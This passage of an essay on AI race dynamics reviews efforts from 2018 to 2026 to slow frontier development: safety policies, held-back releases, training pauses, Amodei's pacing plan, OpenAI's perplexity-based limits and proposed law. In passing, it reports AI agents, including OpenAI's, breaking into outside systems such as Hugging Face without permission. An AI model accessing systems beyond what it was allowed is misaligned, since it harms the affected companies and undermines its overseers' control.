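Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The clause's logic is that once a dangerous system is available, a second one adds less danger, so strict safeguards on the second achieve less. This is reasonable for a single case, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower everyone's standards. The condition that OpenAI remain more protective, presumably than its rival, limits how far it could relax its own safeguards in response. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according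 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Under this policy, the amount of care depends on the size of the lead, much as in the Armstrong result. With rivals so close, Anthropic may rarely have a lead that it considers significant. The change is stronger evidence of race dynamics than the reports about testing times, because the company itself made its restraint depend on its rivals. It does not show that Anthropic has since trained or released a model it would otherwise have held back, because companies can be more careful than their policies require.

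### Evidence that racing is not forced

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. If one laboratory publicly adopts a good practice, customers, employees and governments can ask why the others have not done the same. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Its best example is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024.

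The order of events fits the argument, but it does not prove that the later companies were copying. Governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and OpenAI may already have been working on its own policy. A policy is also easier to copy than a costly safeguard. Later events suggest that companies can copy looser rules as well as stricter ones. OpenAI's rival clause appeared in 2025 and Anthropic's weaker pledge in 2026, and a company that wants to relax its rules can now cite both.

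Companies have also held models back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year, and Anthropic did not release its first chatbot in 2022. Each developer had little reason to fear that a rival would release something better the next week, so all three cases fit the idea that a lead makes restraint easier. OpenAI's pauses of 2026 are harder to explain this way, because its rivals were close behind. The company stopped two weeks of reinforcement-learning training and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of its models had just broken into another company's systems, which must have made the danger look more immediate.

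Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, rejects the idea that developers have no choice but to race. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared them to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints might get there first, but might also break the ice under everyone, including themselves. In a classic arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. On the ice, a person may do better by walking even if someone else is running, because a second runner makes the ice more likely to break.

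Whether she is right depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be to come second. Armstrong's model has the same trade-off. When e = 0, no team has a reason to give up any safety, and even at higher values the follower sometimes prefers to let the leader win. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that racing is not in a developer's own interest, partly because people overestimate what the winner would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could also lead states towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

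The case is most persuasive for people who already think the danger is large. A manager who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand will see little reason to give up a lead. If the managers in a race disagree about the danger, the most optimistic will move fastest and put pressure on the rest, so the race can continue even though most of them would prefer to slow down.

### Competition and the variety of research

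Sutskever complained that scaling left "more companies than ideas." If he is right, rivalry has narrowed the range of research, but his complaint is not about accidents.

Racing could plausibly discourage original research, because new ideas are riskier than proven methods. A laboratory without close rivals can tolerate some failures, but one that might lose its place in seven weeks has a reason to stick to what works and to copy what worked for others. Patent races similarly lead several companies to pay for the same discovery. Secrecy adds to the duplication, because laboratories that do not publish their results may repeat one another's failed experiments.

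The history partly supports Sutskever. Most of the models that followed GPT-3 were large transformers trained to predict text, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI presented o1. But o1 was a new approach, and it came from a laboratory under strong competitive pressure. Competition can encourage a company to try something different when the usual method becomes too expensive, which may be why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

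Companies may also use similar methods because those methods work. Nearly all of them use transformers, but so do university researchers, who are under much less pressure to beat a rival's release. Separating the effect of competition from the effect of the methods' success would require knowing which ideas the laboratories tried and dropped. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so its researchers may have tried many more ideas than appear in its released models.

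## Attempts to slow down or coordinate, from 2018 to 2026

If developers are not forced to race, they should sometimes be able to slow down. Since 2018, they have tried to slow down, or others have asked them to, in five main ways.

| Form | What it means | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | A developer says in advance what it will do if something happens | OpenAI's Charter (2018), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) |
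| Holding back a release | A developer keeps a finished model from the public | GPT-2 (2019), GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's newest models (2026) |
| Delaying training | A developer stops a training run, starts it late or waits before using one model to build the next | The open letter of March 2023 (a request), OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay (2026) |
| Agreement among firms | Several developers accept the same rules | Seoul commitments (2024), White House accord and OpenAI's proposed limits (2026) |
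| Law | A government sets the rules and can enforce them | Anthropic's proposed waiting period (2026) |

### Promises about what a company will do later

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions.

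Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes Greg Brockman making a similar point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In the terms of Armstrong's model, OpenAI was promising to feel no enmity towards a careful rival. There is no public sign that OpenAI has acted on the promise, so it has not had to give anything up. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals are careful and how close they are, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

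Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old text and that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4. The original promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which the new policy did not describe in detail.

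The policy still led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. But a company can rewrite its own promises, and Anthropic did so again in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Keeping finished models back

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse with outside researchers and to train a program that recognised GPT-2's text about 95 percent of the time. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

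In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full-size GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model like it from the public for about six months. The delay cost OpenAI little because it had no product to sell at the time. The absence of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

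Holding back a model cost companies more in 2026, because they now earned their money by selling access to models. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

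Holding back a release keeps the model away from criminals, but the company can keep using it internally. Internal use mattered little for GPT-2. By 2026, however, companies were using their models to help build the next ones, so a company could stop releasing models and still speed up development.

### Delaying training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the best-known call for a delay. Its open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public, verifiable and joined by every major developer, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

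No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. Musk announced xAI in July. The signers gave up little by signing, and no one has measured any delay caused by the letter, though it may have helped bring AI risk to governments' attention.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because laboratories would not have known what to do with the time. He says the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about experiments is fair, but the signers of the 2023 call for a pause also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors, which did not depend on what the models could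 do. Amodei was asking for much the same things by late 2026.

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 after AI agents from several developers, including its own, reached outside systems without permission. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

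OpenAI described the cost of the pauses without giving a number, and outsiders have little evidence from which to estimate it. By 22 November the company was publishing pre-training results for GPT-6.2 and a later internal model, both much better than its models of a year earlier, as thezvi points out. These results show that OpenAI had stronger models despite the pauses, but not when it trained them.

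### From the Seoul commitments to the White House accord

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

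In Seoul, most of the leading developers formally promised to stop if they crossed certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and the agreement included no penalty. It mainly led more companies to publish frameworks, though not all of the signers did so on time. Anthropic's later decision to drop its pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul.

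In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the same phrase for the plan he published on 12 September, which linked to the letter. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should stop training.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and progress had accelerated since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

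- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank, which is a precedent for placing evaluators inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported the plan, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

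WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Epoch AI's public index shows no such doubling, so people inside a laboratory may see an acceleration before others can. But according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

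Agreeing to limit the pace of development is legally harder, because competitors that jointly hold back a product can violate antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and leaves the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. These measures could make a company more careful, but it could adopt all of them without slowing down.

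### What Anthropic's delay and waiting period would achieve

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presented this as one of several voluntary steps towards the law he wants. The company had decided that the next generation needed better protection against theft of its parameters and better alignment, meaning that a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

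Anthropic had also shifted dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people were only about 2 percent of its workforce, but a larger share of those who could train a frontier model. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

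Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress equals 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error on a single model's score. Six weeks could still be enough for Anthropic to lose first place for a while, since leading models seldom stay on top for long.

The effect on the whole field is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its median estimate was that the pre-training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the late run can start with better methods, and because other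 laboratories are not delayed.

Delaying the use of new models to build later ones is less conspicuous than other measures but may have a greater effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new model this way. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days for any model with significantly greater capabilities and lets a government agency lengthen it.

The wait slows the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose a laboratory needs 90 days to build a better model and cannot start until it can use the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens each cycle to 104 days, and a 75-day wait lengthens it to 165. If AI later shortens the work to 30 days, the same 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by almost half, to 44 days. A fixed wait therefore has a proportionally larger effect as research gets faster. The real effect would be smaller than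 in this example, because the laboratory can keep using the older model during the wait.

Lifland estimates the following median delays, assuming that laboratories keep to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
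| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He stresses that the uncertainty is large. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Such broad coverage would be hard to enforce, because a company could dispute whether a new version is significantly better than the last, or release many small updates that each fall below the threshold.

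Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Other news may have moved the price. But if a public show of caution raises a company's value, the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than the lost weeks suggest.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they write that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

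In a 2023 statement on superintelligence, OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. They also wanted the public to decide the limits for such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. OpenAI later released many stronger models without such an agreement.

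What was new in 2026 was a proposed measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at a loss of 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

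Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their chains of reasoning. Citing Reuters, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the plan's main gap is that it does not specify exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

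Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss accounts for better pre-training methods, which lower loss even when compute stays the same. However, the figures for GPT-4o and o3 show that a laboratory could respect the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Developers also test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

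Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's 30 November text gives governments no specific role and sets no penalty for a laboratory that breaks the limit. Amodei welcomed the use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but wants the law to specify what happens when a company crosses a threshold.

### A law and the charge of regulatory capture

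Amodei's outline for American legislation has five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to control the pace of frontier development. That power would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. It could cover models that a company uses only internally, which holding back a release does not restrict.

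Critics who share his worries doubt that such rules would have much effect. thezvi thinks a company could satisfy a risk-report requirement without taking it seriously, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects endless disputes over whether a given model is safe enough. He prefers a cap on the compute companies can use for AI research and development, because inspectors could check it without agreeing about risk.

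A different objection is that Anthropic wants regulation for its own benefit. Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to serve themselves, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the state laws it encouraged were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

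This addresses the complaint about start-ups fairly well. It is less help to a company just above the threshold, which would have the same duties as Anthropic but far less money to meet them. The market could become harder to enter, to the benefit of a few giants.

The proposal of November 2026 does not look much like an attempt at regulatory capture, however. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A waiting period would also most constrain the companies whose models do the most research, including Anthropic. Anthropic may still gain from looking responsible, but that would not stop the rule from reducing risk.

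### Trump and China

Neither the US nor China, the two countries whose governments matter most, has agreed to a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Chinese state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan also calls for tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

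The United States and China have at least begun to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. A reporting channel can help contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't slow AI development.

How much this matters depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States alone took that extra time, it could use up its whole lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei hopes to avoid this partly by lengthening the lead with export controls. thezvi thinks the lead is already safer than it looks, because a developer that is good at following might not push the frontier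 much further on its own.

Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Neither can prove how many years are needed, and attempts to slow development have so far gained weeks or months.

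### Does restraint by one company hold?

Rivals have mostly copied commitments that require little sacrifice. Several companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and within days of Amodei's essay, OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. Amodei suggests that recruiting is one reason companies copy each other. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This could spread policies that researchers like, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up months of training.

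Costly restraint has not spread as clearly. Google released a new model, Gemini 4 Neon, in mid-November, after OpenAI's September pause and two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Google may have tested the model thoroughly, so the release isn't evidence of carelessness. But customers who wanted a new model that autumn could get one from a company that had not paused. Anthropic's delay came about two months after OpenAI's pause, though Amodei attributed it to his company's own standards.

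Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they cannot do this alone for long, and OpenAI has called for common standards for that reason. Commentators read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that pacing has to be industry-wide, but a prospectus must warn investors about risks to the business, so such a statement is partly a legal precaution.

OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. This lack of information is easier to fix than the disadvantage of falling behind. If every frontier company had embedded evaluators who could report publicly on its pauses, a company that slowed down could at least find out whether its rivals had done the same.
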